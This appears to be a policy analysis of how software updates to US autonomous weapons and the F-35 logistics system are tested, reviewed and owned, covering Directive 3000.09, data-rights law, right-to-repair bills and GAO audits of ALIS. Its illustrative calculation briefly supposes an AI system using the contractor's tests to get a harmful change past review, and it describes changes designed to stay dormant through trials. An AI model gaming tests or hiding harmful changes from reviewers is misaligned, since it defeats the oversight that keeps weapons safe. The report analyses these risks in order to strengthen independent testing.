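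The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise the judgement beforehand, when deciding whether to use the weapon.

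The last human decision may therefore come before the software picks a target. If an update has changed how the software picks, no one is left to object before the attack. Most of the remaining protection is built into the weapon. The directive requires the weapon to complete an attack within the area and time that commanders intended, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator. These limits protect a village outside the area but not a bus inside it, and they work only if the update can't change them. Designers could keep the limits in a separate component, which a different office tests and signs, so that one bad release can't alter both the target selection and the limits.

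Autonomy also makes a weapon easier to degrade. A pilot can often work around a failed display, but a drone whose autonomy program fails may have to return to base, if it can still navigate.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires when the software changes

The directive's January 2023 text has two main rules for changed software, one about testing and one about senior approval.

The testing rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's first operational test, any change needs enough testing to show that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools where they can and look for new *operating states* (conditions such as searching, tracking or attacking). DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, can direct further tests of each new or altered state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, for instance what lets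 it go from tracking to attacking, the whole weapon may need another operational test. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more tests.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a second under secretary before formal development and again before units receive them. An update needs a new review if it changes the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Updates are compared with the version that the officials approved, so twenty small ones could together require a new review, but only if someone tracks their combined effect.

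A team that adds a new class of target can see that the change may need a review. Nobody will request a review for an undiscovered error or a hidden change, so testing has to catch them.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do some operator-supervised defences against incoming weapons, including those that protect crewed ships. The destroyer's radar filter would therefore probably need the tests but not the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules. Congress has since required notification of these waivers, as recorded in the AI law database AGORA under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

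Before units receive an autonomous weapon that needs the review, tests must also show that programmers can change its software quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement makes it easier to fix a fault once somebody has noticed it.

These rules may change often. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate panel has approved rules that would require a means of stopping an autonomous weapon, fail-safe manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous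 Weapons Rules*). After a first wrong attack, the records would help investigators trace it to a particular update.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the links combine and aren't estimates for any real weapon.

Suppose that a flaw escapes the contractor's tests 1 time in 10, the government's tests 1 time in 5, and early detection in the field 1 time in 2. If these chances are independent, the flaw survives all three with probability

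1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/100.

Out of 100 flaws, 10 get past the contractor, 2 of those get past the government, and 1 is still there after the first weeks of use.

Now suppose that the government relies on the contractor's own test setup and misses whatever the contractor missed. The government's tests may be just as good as before when judged alone, missing only 20 of the 100 flaws. But those 20 now include all 10 that the contractor missed, so the second round of tests catches nothing new. The probability becomes

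1/10 × 1 × 1/2 = 5/100.

Real programs probably fall somewhere in between. If the government missed 6 of every 10 flaws that the contractor had missed, the result would be 3 in 100. The middle factor matters most here, and to calculate it a program office has to know which flaws each side missed, because the government's overall success rate isn't enough.

Current policy makes tests less independent in some ways and more independent in others. Under the Department of War instruction, contractors and government testers are to carry out developmental testing together, and operational testers are to accept validated automated results as evidence where they are realistic enough. Developmental and operational testers may use data from the same event but must evaluate it separately. They may well reach different conclusions, but neither group can observe a situation that the data leaves out. The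 instruction also requires periodic independent government tests, but these concern cybersecurity. A third-party laboratory can also keep tests separate, and Liu and Noble describe one that verifies munitions built to the Air Force's shared design standard.

A good argument for sharing is that running the same test twice wastes time that a program could use for a different test. In the example, the government gains nothing from owning a second copy of the contractor's simulator, but it might gain a lot from a week of radar recordings that the contractor has never seen.

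The 1 in 10 chance of passing the contractor's tests is suited to honest errors. An attacker who can run those tests beforehand will submit only a change that passes, so this first factor becomes 1. The attacker's chance of success is then 10 in 100 if the government runs independent tests, and 50 in 100 if it repeats the contractor's. The same applies to an AI system that can run the tests and is trying to get a harmful change past them. These figures assume the attacker already has access, which may be the hardest part.

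A *staged release*, in which one squadron gets the new version first, can limit how many aircraft receive a flaw. Suppose the fleet has 400 aircraft in squadrons of 20, and that with independent tests, 2 of 100 flaws remain at release. If every squadron installs each release at once, both flaws reach all 400 aircraft. If one squadron flies the release first and discovers one of the flaws, that flaw reaches only 20 aircraft, while the other still reaches 400. Counting an aircraft once for each flaw it receives, the total falls from 800 to 420. With shared tests, 10 flaws remain, and if the first squadron discovers 5 of them, the total falls from 4,000 to 2,100. The staged release therefore roughly halves the exposure in either case, while using shared tests instead of independent ones multiplies it by five.

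But one squadron may not find half of the flaws. Suppose a flaw shows up on average once in 1,000 flights, and the squadron makes 60 flights a week. A two-week trial would have about an 11 per cent chance of revealing it, and the squadron would need almost twelve weeks for an even chance. The whole fleet, flying at the same rate, would have about a 91 per cent chance in two weeks, but every aircraft would already have the flaw. A fault that appears only near an enemy radar might never show up in a peacetime trial, and an attacker could design a change to stay inactive until the trial is over.

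### Objections and replies

Differences between weapons limit what a single update can do. A change to a fighter's radar program won't run on a submarine, and even aircraft of the same type have different hardware and run different software releases. Anyone who wanted to disable several kinds of weapon would have to repeat most of the work for each.

This is a good reason to doubt that one bad update could disable a whole military. It is much less reassuring within a single type of aircraft, where a common release can reach hundreds of planes. The Air Force is also deliberately making its weapons more alike. Liu and Noble want an arrangement in which "any compliant software runs on any compliant hardware", and they list the F-35, F-22, B-2 and MQ-9 among the aircraft adopting a common message standard. The standard alone wouldn't spread a fault, because programs can share a message format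 without sharing code. Liu and Noble also report that the adopting programs have added their own extensions and need translators to communicate. A shared component is riskier, because a flaw in it goes into every program that includes it.

Many weapons don't have a constant network connection. Some aircraft receive their data from a portable drive, and a submarine on patrol may be out of contact for long periods. An intruder can't steer such a weapon remotely, so a harmful change has to work without further instructions. This makes redirection considerably harder, because the attacker has to predict the situation and can't correct a mistake.

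But maintainers carry approved updates across the air gap themselves, so anything wrong with an update, whether deliberate or accidental, can reach the weapon without a network connection. A ship that installs a release three months late may benefit from problems other ships have already found, but if it already has the flaw, it may wait just as long for the repair. The ground systems that hold maintenance records, where degrading a weapon takes the fewest steps, usually need a network to function.

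A stronger objection is that humans approve releases, and a person can refuse an update that seems odd even if it has passed every automated test. The Pentagon's new instruction requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions and treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain "fully accountable" for such code, which gives them a reason to read it carefully. At one Navy weapons centre, teams reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*.

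Those reviewers clearly don't approve everything, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 30 per cent of changes they accept are harmful. A reviewer who catches clumsy code may still miss a harmful change designed to look ordinary. The rule also applies only once somebody has decided which functions are safety-critical, and the radar filter could plausibly be classified either way. Officials later in the process work mainly from test results and scans, and the instruction directs authorising officials to accept standard evidence from other software factories to avoid repeating assessments. A result from a test that the contractor didn't design would give an official evidence for refusing a bad release, rather than having to trust the contractor's process or delay the release on a hunch.

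## What contracts and law say about who controls the software

The Navy needs permission and a copy of the code before its engineers can read the new radar filter's code or hire a second company to test it. Its contract with the radar's maker may provide both, one, or neither. Permission depends mostly on who paid to develop the software, and getting a copy depends on whether the program office asked for it before signing the contract.

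### How funding decides the government's rights

The U.S. Code's *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data* sets the basic rule for technical data. If the government paid for all of an item's development, it may use the data however it likes and give it to anyone. If the company paid for all of it, the company may stop the government from passing the data to outsiders. If both paid, they normally have to negotiate the rights, preferably before they sign the contract.

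Under this law, technical data includes a program's documentation but not the program itself. The Pentagon's acquisition rules (DFARS) apply a similar funding test to software that companies write for the military and sort the results into standard categories.

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and share for any purpose |
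| Government-purpose rights | Both sides paid | Use and change; share with other companies for government work but not for commercial sale. Normally become unlimited after five years |
| Limited rights | The company paid; technical data only | Use inside the government; share outside it only in a few cases, such as emergency repair |
| Restricted rights | The company paid; software only | Run on a limited number of computers, back up and modify; share outside the government only in narrow cases |
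| Negotiated licence | The two sides agree on something else | Whatever the licence permits |
| Commercial licence | The company sells the software to the public | Whatever the seller's usual terms permit, unless they conflict with federal law |

Despite their name, restricted rights let the government modify the program. But this permission may be of little use if the contract didn't require the company to deliver the source code.

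The government has the least control over commercial software. If a ship's console runs Windows, the government gets roughly the same software terms as any large customer, which don't normally include the source code. A newer firm that develops drone software with investors' money may also be able to sell it on its own terms. The law presumes that a company developed a commercial product at private expense unless someone shows otherwise.

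Suppose the radar's maker spent $6 million of its own money on a program that tells birds from aircraft at airports, and the Navy then paid $4 million to adapt it for small drones. If nobody can separate the two pieces of work, the Navy normally gets government-purpose rights in the whole program. It could hire a rival to correct the program on Navy ships, but for the first five years the rival couldn't sell it to an airport. The Navy would get the same rights if the maker had spent $9 million and the Navy $1 million.

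If the drone code is in its own module, the Navy has unlimited rights in that module and only restricted rights in the rest. It could publish the module, but that may not help much if the module works only with the airport program, which the Navy can't freely give to another company.

It can be hard to tell who paid to develop a piece of software. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must not count a company's spending on independent research and development as federal money, but companies can often recover much of this spending through the overhead they charge on government contracts. The Pentagon may therefore have paid indirectly for a large part of software that legally counts as privately developed.

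### Exceptions that help with repair

Even when a company paid for everything, it can't use the funding rule to withhold the data needed to install, operate or maintain an item, or to train people on it. This exception doesn't cover "detailed manufacturing or process data", so it applies to a manual that explains how to replace a circuit card but probably not to the drawings for making a new one.

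The government may also share restricted data with outsiders for emergency repair and overhaul, if it notifies the company and the recipients don't pass the data on. Under a separate part of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may give certain support contractors access to technical data delivered under a contract so that they can advise the government independently. An outside engineer could therefore sometimes review the radar's documents even though the Navy couldn't give them to a competitor.

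The rules for interfaces favour the government more. When a weapon has a modular design, the government normally gets government-purpose rights in the technical data describing how the modules connect. This applies even if the company paid to develop the connection, though the Pentagon then has to negotiate compensation. These rights let a second company attach a new tracking program to the radar without seeing how the old one works. This helps the Navy replace a supplier, but it doesn't help anyone find a fault inside a module the Navy keeps.

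None of these exceptions requires a contractor to hand over source code. The Pentagon also generally can't refuse to consider a bid because the company won't sell rights that the law lets it keep. It can offer to buy those rights, and the price tends to be lower before it awards the contract.

### What missing rights have meant for other weapons

GAO's 2025 review of weapon sustainment described the Pentagon's old preference for contractor support. That preference left some programs trying to buy technical data long after they had bought the weapon, when there was only one seller. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* reports that an Army helicopter program that wanted to maintain its own rotor blades was quoted $990 million for the technical data, and an Army drone program that wanted to analyse its depot maintenance was quoted $2 billion. These were asking prices, so they reflect the companies'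 bargaining position more than the value of the data.

The Army didn't buy the data rights it needed when it first acquired the Stryker armoured vehicle, and later found that it couldn't repair or modify the vehicles itself or get companies to compete to supply parts. Limited data rights have also made it hard for the Air Force to upgrade the KC-46 tanker and special versions of the C-130J transport. The government's data rights for the F-35 have similar gaps. In other cases, the government had a claim to the data but overlooked an incorrect restriction label, or never listed the data as something the contractor had to deliver.

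The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* argues that a lack of data rights isn't the main reason equipment sits idle. It cites a GAO study of Army ground vehicles in which a shortage of parts was the biggest problem. For the Bradley fighting vehicle, missing parts accounted for 70 per cent of the readiness shortfall.

This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a change in the law to get most broken vehicles moving again. But the two causes overlap. The Army may lack a part because the only company with the drawings has stopped making it or has a long queue of orders, as the Stryker's history suggests. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the missing parts another company could have made with the right data, and the argument can't be settled without that number.

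DOT&E found that F-22 maintainers rely on contractors to diagnose hardware failures. Airmen may well be able to replace a failed component once they know which one it is. But on an aircraft with so much software, identifying it can mean interpreting fault codes and logs, and a software error can look like broken hardware. If the contractor makes the diagnosis, it also has a large say in whether the problem is attributed to a part or to its own code.

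Missing manuals, locked diagnostic tools or a lack of training could each make maintainers rely on a contractor. Better data rights would help with the first two.

### What full rights don't supply

Even if the Navy has unlimited rights in the radar filter and a complete copy of its source code, it may not be able to produce a working replacement.

The Navy first needs the *build environment*, which includes the exact versions of the compiler, libraries and settings that turn the code into the program on the ship. Small differences in these can change how the program behaves or stop it from working. The Navy can check whether it has everything by building the current release itself and comparing the result with the file the contractor delivered. If they don't match, something is missing, or the build process adds details such as dates that differ each time. A program office would do well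 to try this while the contractor is still under contract and willing to answer questions.

If the ship's computer accepts only files signed with the contractor's private key, it will reject a correction that Navy engineers had the legal right to make. Data rights don't ordinarily include this key, and contractors have good reason to guard it. The Navy could ask for a ship that also accepts a government key, but it has to specify this in the design, preferably before the hardware goes into service.

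The Navy would also need the laboratory and the engineers. CSIS adds that somebody has to keep the data up to date, which is especially demanding for software. A copy of the code from 2022 is of little use for fixing a fault in the 2026 release. The Pentagon also lacks a central store for the data it buys, and services have bought data because they didn't know another service already had it.

If the government or a company it hires changes the original design, responsibility for keeping the weapon safe and reliable also moves to the Pentagon. A contractor could reasonably refuse responsibility for a radar if someone else had rewritten its filter.

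### Repairing a part and changing a program

In 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll used a fin from a Black Hawk helicopter's external fuel tank to argue for repair rights. The supplier charged $14,000 for a replacement. Driscoll's team scanned the part, worked out how to make it and printed a prototype for $3,000, within 43 days. Driscoll said the new fin was much stronger.

The fin is a persuasive example partly because it contains no software, so the team could see and measure all of it. An engineer can't scan a radar computer to learn the rules its filter uses to discard data, and replacing the computer with an identical one installs the same filter.

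The *right to repair*, as its supporters in Congress use the phrase, means access to the parts, tools and information that troops need to fix their equipment. For a modern weapon, that must include some software, such as the diagnostic program that reads fault codes. But a maintainer can use that program without seeing the code of the radar it examines. Inspecting the filter requires the source code and someone who understands it, and changing it also requires the build environment, the laboratory and an accepted signature.

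Repair access would mostly limit how long a weapon stays degraded, for instance by letting technicians confirm that a wrongly grounded aircraft has sound parts. Inspection could catch a harmful change before an official approves it, but the official's decision would be informed only if a reviewer found the fault and reported it to them. The ability to change the software matters most after a fault has reached the fleet, particularly if the contractor is compromised or unwilling to help.

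### What Congress dropped in 2025

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. For fiscal 2026, the House and Senate passed versions with different repair provisions.

The Senate wanted contractors to supply "instructions for continued operational readiness". It borrowed the idea from civil aviation, where operators get instructions for keeping their aircraft airworthy. The House wanted contractors to give the Pentagon "fair and reasonable access" to the parts, tools and information the contractors use for repairs, on terms like those they offer distributors. Both versions exempted commercial items, according to CSIS. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, had introduced a separate bill similar to the House version.

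The House bill also contained a rival proposal, *data as a service*. The contractor would keep the technical data and software, and the Pentagon would pay each time it used them to repair or produce a part. Maintainers would always get the latest version, and the company would get steady income without showing its designs to competitors.

This arrangement might work well for a rarely used drawing in peacetime. In a war, though, a unit that can't reach the contractor's system can't get the data unless it has kept a copy. If someone corrupts the data at the source, every unit that looks it up gets the same wrong instructions. The military would therefore depend on the contractor to run one more service.

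Negotiators from the two chambers then wrote a final text that left out nearly all of this. The White House had publicly supported the Warren–Sheehy reform, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress’ final defense bill*. The two senators accused Congress of siding with contractors over service members. In its *Weekly Spotlight* (2025), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigned for the provisions, blamed industry lobbyists. It noted that even a clause it had opposed for conceding too much to weapons makers had failed.

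Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA* reports that the final act dropped most of the right-to-repair reforms. The act did keep an inventory of repair data. That is a modest result, but an office that doesn't know what repair data it already owns can't use it and may pay for it again.

### The 2027 bills

Congress tried again in 2026, and this time the House went further. In June its Armed Services Committee added repair language to the fiscal 2027 bill and approved the whole bill 44 to 12, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). Representative Maggie Goodlander, a New Hampshire Democrat, said the provisions would close loopholes that prevent troops from repairing equipment.

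*Amendment to H.R. 8800*, which Goodlander (2026) offered to the committee, would make government-purpose rights the default for all technical data, software and software documentation that a company delivers under a Pentagon contract. A company that wanted tighter restrictions would have to show "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to them, list each item, document its private funding and mark the restricted portions. If it failed to do so, the default would apply.

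In the radar example, the maker would have to prove that it spent the $6 million on the airport program and identify the code it paid for. A company with poor records from fifteen years ago could find that difficult, even if its claim is true. The text has no express exemption for commercial software, though a seller could presumably use its ordinary licence and its private funding to argue for tighter terms.

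The default covers only what a company delivers. If the Navy's contract asks for the finished program but not the source code, the Navy gets broad rights in a file that its engineers can't easily read. Goodlander's text doesn't require the contractor to deliver anything more. It also applies only to new solicitations and awards, so it wouldn't change the contracts for weapons already in service. A new support contract for an old fighter could come under it, but the contractor could still try to prove it had paid for the original code.

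The amendment would give the government less than it has now in one respect. The Pentagon already claims unlimited rights in operation and maintenance data, including for items a company developed with its own money. Contractors have complained about this for years because it lets the data reach their commercial competitors, as Law360's *The Pros and Cons of the Senate’s DOD Data Rights Plan* explained when senators made a similar proposal. The amendment would reduce these rights to government-purpose rights unless the parties agreed otherwise. It would also let the Pentagon share detailed manufacturing data in wartime or a contingency if the original supplier couldn't meet the need.

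The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill takes a similar approach. The committee says it would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and shift the burden of proof to contractors that want to restrict technical data. The bill would also hold contractors accountable for false claims of restriction and let the military hire other companies for repairs during wartime and contingency operations, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026).

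The House passed its bill, which included repair provisions, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The narrow margin is weak evidence of how members viewed the repair provisions, since the same vote covered a $1.15 trillion budget and hundreds of other matters. In the Senate, a 50–46 vote fell short of the votes needed to bring the bill to the floor. POGO wrote on 18 September that negotiators might work directly from the Senate committee's text.

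*Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) described the dispute as still contentious in late October. In December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed only House documents and no compromise text. Congress had therefore probably not settled the matter, and the older funding rules still applied. The provisions may not survive even with support in both chambers, because negotiators removed similar ones a year earlier.

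### Readiness against investment

The military complains mostly about delays. A unit overseas may have to ship broken equipment home or wait for the contractor to send a technician, even when its own mechanics could do the work. In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-in-command told Congress that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). Cost is also a concern. CSIS estimates that sustainment makes up about 70 per cent of a weapon's total cost, and a contractor with no competition can charge more for it.

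Contractors reply that they invest their own money because they expect to keep what they invent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the 2026 proposals "a solution in search of a problem" in *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025). It argued that companies should own the inventions they paid for, many of which also have civilian uses, and that the existing balance protected the Pentagon's access to critical data.

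In *Letter to National Defense Industrial Association Debunking Myths About Right to Repair*, Warren told the contractors' association that its attacks on the right to repair rested on "unproven conjectures and self-serving projections". She saw no real basis for the opposition except the profits of some of the largest contractors.

The investment argument is stronger for companies that sell only to the military. Government-purpose rights stop a rival from selling the airport program to airports, which protects a firm with a large civilian business. They give a military-only firm much less protection, because government work is nearly its whole market. A rival could get the firm's code from the Pentagon and bid for the next support contract without having paid for the research.

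It is hard to predict how much investment would fall. According to CSIS, the Navy and Air Force saved a lot of money and got more reliable missiles when they brought in second suppliers in the 1970s and 1980s, but making companies hand their designs to competitors was very controversial. Both companies still had to manufacture those missiles, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy, so its developer has more to lose from sharing it. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that some intellectual property scholars nevertheless think the 2027 provisions would protect patents and trade secrets.

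The safety objection also depends on what people want to do with the data. An airman who replaces a pump using the manufacturer's manual adds little risk, but another company that rewrites flight-control code from incomplete documents could kill the crew. *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness*, a paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, an engineers' society, calls for "carefully scoped data-access policies". That seems sensible for flight-control software, but it isn't a good reason to withhold a repair manual.

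Several of the organisations in this debate get money from interested companies. Going by their past disclosures, defence contractors have funded the Lexington Institute and CSIS, and technology companies have funded ITIF. POGO's policy is to refuse corporate money, but it campaigns openly for the provisions. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake, such as government auditors, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

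### Whether wider access would help attackers

Giving more people the source code creates more places to steal it from. An intruder who gets the radar filter's code can study it for weaknesses, and one who also gets the test recordings can work out which missile the tests omit. Government-purpose rights would let the Pentagon send both to other companies, including small repair firms with weaker security than the original contractor. There is no central store, so nobody can easily keep track of all the copies.

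To change what the ship installs, an attacker who can read the code would still have to get an altered version into the build and obtain a valid signature. Broader data rights increase the risk of a malicious update only if the government also lets more organisations build and sign releases. The government can let a university laboratory examine the filter on an isolated computer without giving it any way to issue an update.

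Keeping the code with the contractor is also risky. If an intruder breaks into the contractor and changes the code, independent reviewers who might notice the change can't see it, and the Navy depends on the compromised company for the repair. For most weapons, giving a few well-protected government teams read access would probably help defenders more than attackers, provided those teams have time to examine the code. Sending full copies to every company that might someday bid for a repair contract is harder to justify.

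## What audits show about the F-35's logistics software

Government auditors have followed the F-35's logistics software for more than a decade. Their reports show the effects of having a contractor write the software, run part of it, and control code that the government struggles to get. GAO published the most detailed audit of ALIS, the original system, in March 2020, after visiting five of the ten American F-35 locations and collecting information from users at all ten. ALIS then had more than 65 applications and about 8 million lines of code. One Pentagon official described it as one of the F-35's three major components, along with the airframe and the engine.

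### From the jet to Fort Worth

After a flight, an F-35's unclassified maintenance data moves through ALIS in five steps.

1. During the flight, a removable memory device known as the "brick" stores data about the mission and the condition of the aircraft.
2. On the ground, a reader copies the maintenance data from the brick to the squadron's server, the Standard Operating Unit.
3. Maintainers use their laptops to look up instructions, carry out repairs and record what they did.
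4. The squadron's server sends its data to a national server, the Central Point of Entry. Most countries have one, and the United States has a second for its training bases.
5. The national server passes the data to the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit at Lockheed Martin in Fort Worth, Texas. There is only one of these. All F-35 data goes through it, and Lockheed owns it.

Classified data moves through separate servers. The national server also sends software and data in the other direction, to every squadron in its country, where maintainers see the repair instructions and part records on their laptops. Pilots plan missions in an ALIS application and carry the plan to the jet on the brick.

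Lockheed owns the top unit, developed the applications, and supplies many of the people who keep the squadron servers running. At one Air Force location, about eight contractor employees supported each server, and the Air Force had decided that this wasn't enough. The Marine Corps had planned to use only its own people but couldn't train and keep enough of them. In November 2019 an under secretary of defense told Congress that sending the data through Lockheed's computers had made it unclear who owned the data.

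A bad entry on one squadron's server affects perhaps 10 to 24 aircraft, but a bad file distributed from the top unit in Fort Worth could reach every operator, including foreign air forces. In 2016 GAO warned that ALIS had no backup infrastructure if the system failed. The failures GAO documented in 2020 were smaller than a system-wide outage, and most began with individual parts.

Most of ALIS could degrade an F-35 but not redirect it. The mission-planning application is an exception, because it handles data on navigation, threats and weapons. Pilots at four of the five locations found it slow and hard to navigate, and at two they relied on contractors for help completing tasks in it. A pilot who needs that help may be less likely to notice a wrong entry, though one who knows the mission would probably catch a large error.

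### How a missing record grounds a sound aircraft

Some F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, which is useful because a mechanic can't tell by looking how many hours a part has flown. According to House Oversight Democrats (2020), Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who then ran the F-35 program, testified in July 2020 that these parts involve the maintenance most critical to the jet's safety and capability.

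When a supplier sends a replacement part to a base, ALIS uses a shipping notice to match the part to its electronic record. If the notice is wrong, the part arrives without a usable record. A team from Lockheed and the program office found that such mismatches were a major cause of missing or unusable records, according to Marine Corps Times' *House committee targets Lockheed in probe of F-35 parts problems* (2020). Records can also become corrupted during transfer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Oversight Probes F-35 Sustainment Problems*. Of 263 spare parts that one location received in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record.

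Even when maintainers install a part correctly, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground if the part's records are incomplete, because F-35 policy requires a complete set before a flight. The maintainers then send Lockheed an "action request", for which the Pentagon pays a fee. They can't search other squadrons' requests, so they may wait months for an answer that Lockheed has already given another squadron. One Air Force location had 20 people working full-time to track ALIS problems and press the contractor to fix them.

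Squadron leaders can let a jet fly despite wrong or missing records. At one location they commonly did so with more than 20 such records on a single aircraft. A commander elsewhere usually made maintainers fix the data first but told GAO that in a war the squadron would fly without it. A commander who lets the jet fly, knowing what is missing, makes a military decision about the risk. It is harder to say who decided when the jet stays on the ground, because the grounding results from a supplier's clerical error and a sensible safety policy rather than anyone's choice to take the aircraft out of service.

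In the year to September 2019, unresolved requests, mostly about part records, grounded aircraft at one location for 9,262 hours, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours. If "possible" means every hour of the year, the location lost the equivalent of one aircraft in twelve for the whole year. A much larger location lost 16,221 hours, or 2 per cent, to ALIS problems. On the same basis, that is slightly under two aircraft in roughly ninety.

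These figures leave out the jets that flew despite a warning and the time people spent working around the system. Staff at one location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what ALIS should have tracked. Only two locations measured how much ALIS reduced their aircraft's availability. Other locations recorded such groundings as supply or maintenance problems, so nobody could say how much ALIS reduced availability across the fleet.

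The Pentagon's inspector general estimated that parts without proper records cost more than $300 million in extra labour between 2015 and 2018, and would cost another $55 million a year if nothing changed, according to the House Oversight Committee (2020). An industry source told reporters that the yearly cost was unlikely to stay that high. The share of parts that arrived ready to install had risen from an average of 50 per cent to 87 per cent by April 2020. Lockheed planned to reduce the number of parts that use these records from 1,000 to 400. The Department of Defense also took such steps but told Congress that the long-term solution depended on replacing ALIS.

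The groundings are strong evidence that bad data in a logistics system can keep working fighters on the ground for months, but they are not evidence that a saboteur could break in and plant such data. The errors were accidental, and GAO's auditors interviewed users and counted hours but did not try to break in, as the Pentagon's own security testers do.

An attacker who erased thousands of records just before a war might achieve less than the peacetime figures suggest, because commanders would probably fly anyway. A false record that shows plenty of life left in a worn-out part could be more dangerous, because ALIS would give no warning. Users also told GAO that squadrons used to ignoring false alerts might ignore a real one.

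### Who was meant to write the replacement

Lockheed designed ALIS largely without detailed instructions from its users. The program office listed broad capabilities and relied on the company to lead development. The version with everything needed to complete developmental testing arrived in 2018, eight years late. By September 2019 ALIS had about 4,700 open deficiencies, and about 22 per cent were in the two most serious categories, though some of these were requests for improvements or documents. An Air Force team had traced many of the problems to 15-year-old design choices, such as separate applications with databases that sometimes held conflicting data.

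Three groups were trying to redesign ALIS by then. The Air Force's Kessel Run unit ran a project called Mad Hatter, in which Air Force and contractor programmers built small applications and revised them as maintainers at Nellis Air Force Base tried them out. In July 2019 GAO watched a demonstration of an application that quickly searched repair instructions, a task many maintainers found very hard in ALIS. But Mad Hatter served only one squadron, worked outside the program office's procedures and hadn't connected its applications to the version of ALIS that squadrons were using. Some program officials worried that its commercial tools would make it harder to change contractors later.

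The program office had its own project, ALIS Next, and Lockheed had a third. Through fiscal 2019, the government spent about $28 million on its two projects. Lockheed spent $45 million of its own research money, which meant it could claim tighter control over whatever it built.

The government teams also lacked some of the existing code. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had struggled to get ALIS's source code from Lockheed and didn't know how much they would ever receive. Some officials wanted to redesign the software completely, because most of the code was years out of date and full of security weaknesses. Program officials thought this would take too long and planned to keep some of the old code, so they needed to read it and decide which parts were worth keeping.

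In 2020 the Pentagon announced that a new system, ODIN, would replace ALIS. Government teams would write the software and Lockheed would supply the hardware. That division was less clear by July, when Lockheed received an $87.5 million contract for the move to ODIN. Fick said the company would write code for three ODIN applications, according to IPS News' *Lawmakers Blast Lockheed, DoD Over F-35 Parts Problems*. In 2021 a 42 per cent funding cut led the program to declare a "strategic pause". Squadrons got newer computers, but in 2024 these still ran ALIS software.

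By 2026 it wasn't clear whether ODIN was a different system from ALIS. In one status note on its old recommendations, GAO says that ALIS "has been renamed" ODIN, but in another it says the Pentagon plans to change the name once it has finished upgrading ALIS. ODIN now looks more like an improved ALIS than the separate, government-written system of the 2020 plan. GAO first asked for performance targets in 2014, and in April 2026 the Pentagon showed that it had set them for ODIN, such as how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks. The Pentagon also showed GAO that it had a way to measure ODIN's effect on the fleet.

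In the material reviewed here, GAO doesn't say who writes or owns ODIN. If much of the code still comes from ALIS, Lockheed probably still maintains most of it, and the government's rights may differ from one application to the next. A 2021 law requires the program office to transfer management of F-35 sustainment to the Air Force and Navy by October 2027. The two services will then have to work with whatever software rights the program office obtained.

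### Why so few F-35s are ready

In June 2026 GAO reported that American F-35s could perform all their missions 25 per cent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 38 per cent in fiscal 2021. They could fly and perform at least one mission 44 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent.

The fleet grew by some 350 aircraft over the same years, from about 450 to more than 800. The rates cover only jets that units have on hand, so they give only a rough estimate of aircraft numbers, but they suggest that the number of fully capable jets at any one time rose by about 30, from about 170 in 2021 to about 200 in 2025.

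Software is only one of the reasons for the decline. In a 2024 study, the program office blamed itself and the services for spending on new aircraft while neglecting spare parts and repair depots. It had underestimated how many spares a full fleet would need. Maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, and did inspections one at a time that they could have done together. The fleet also contained several versions of the F-35 that needed different parts and procedures.

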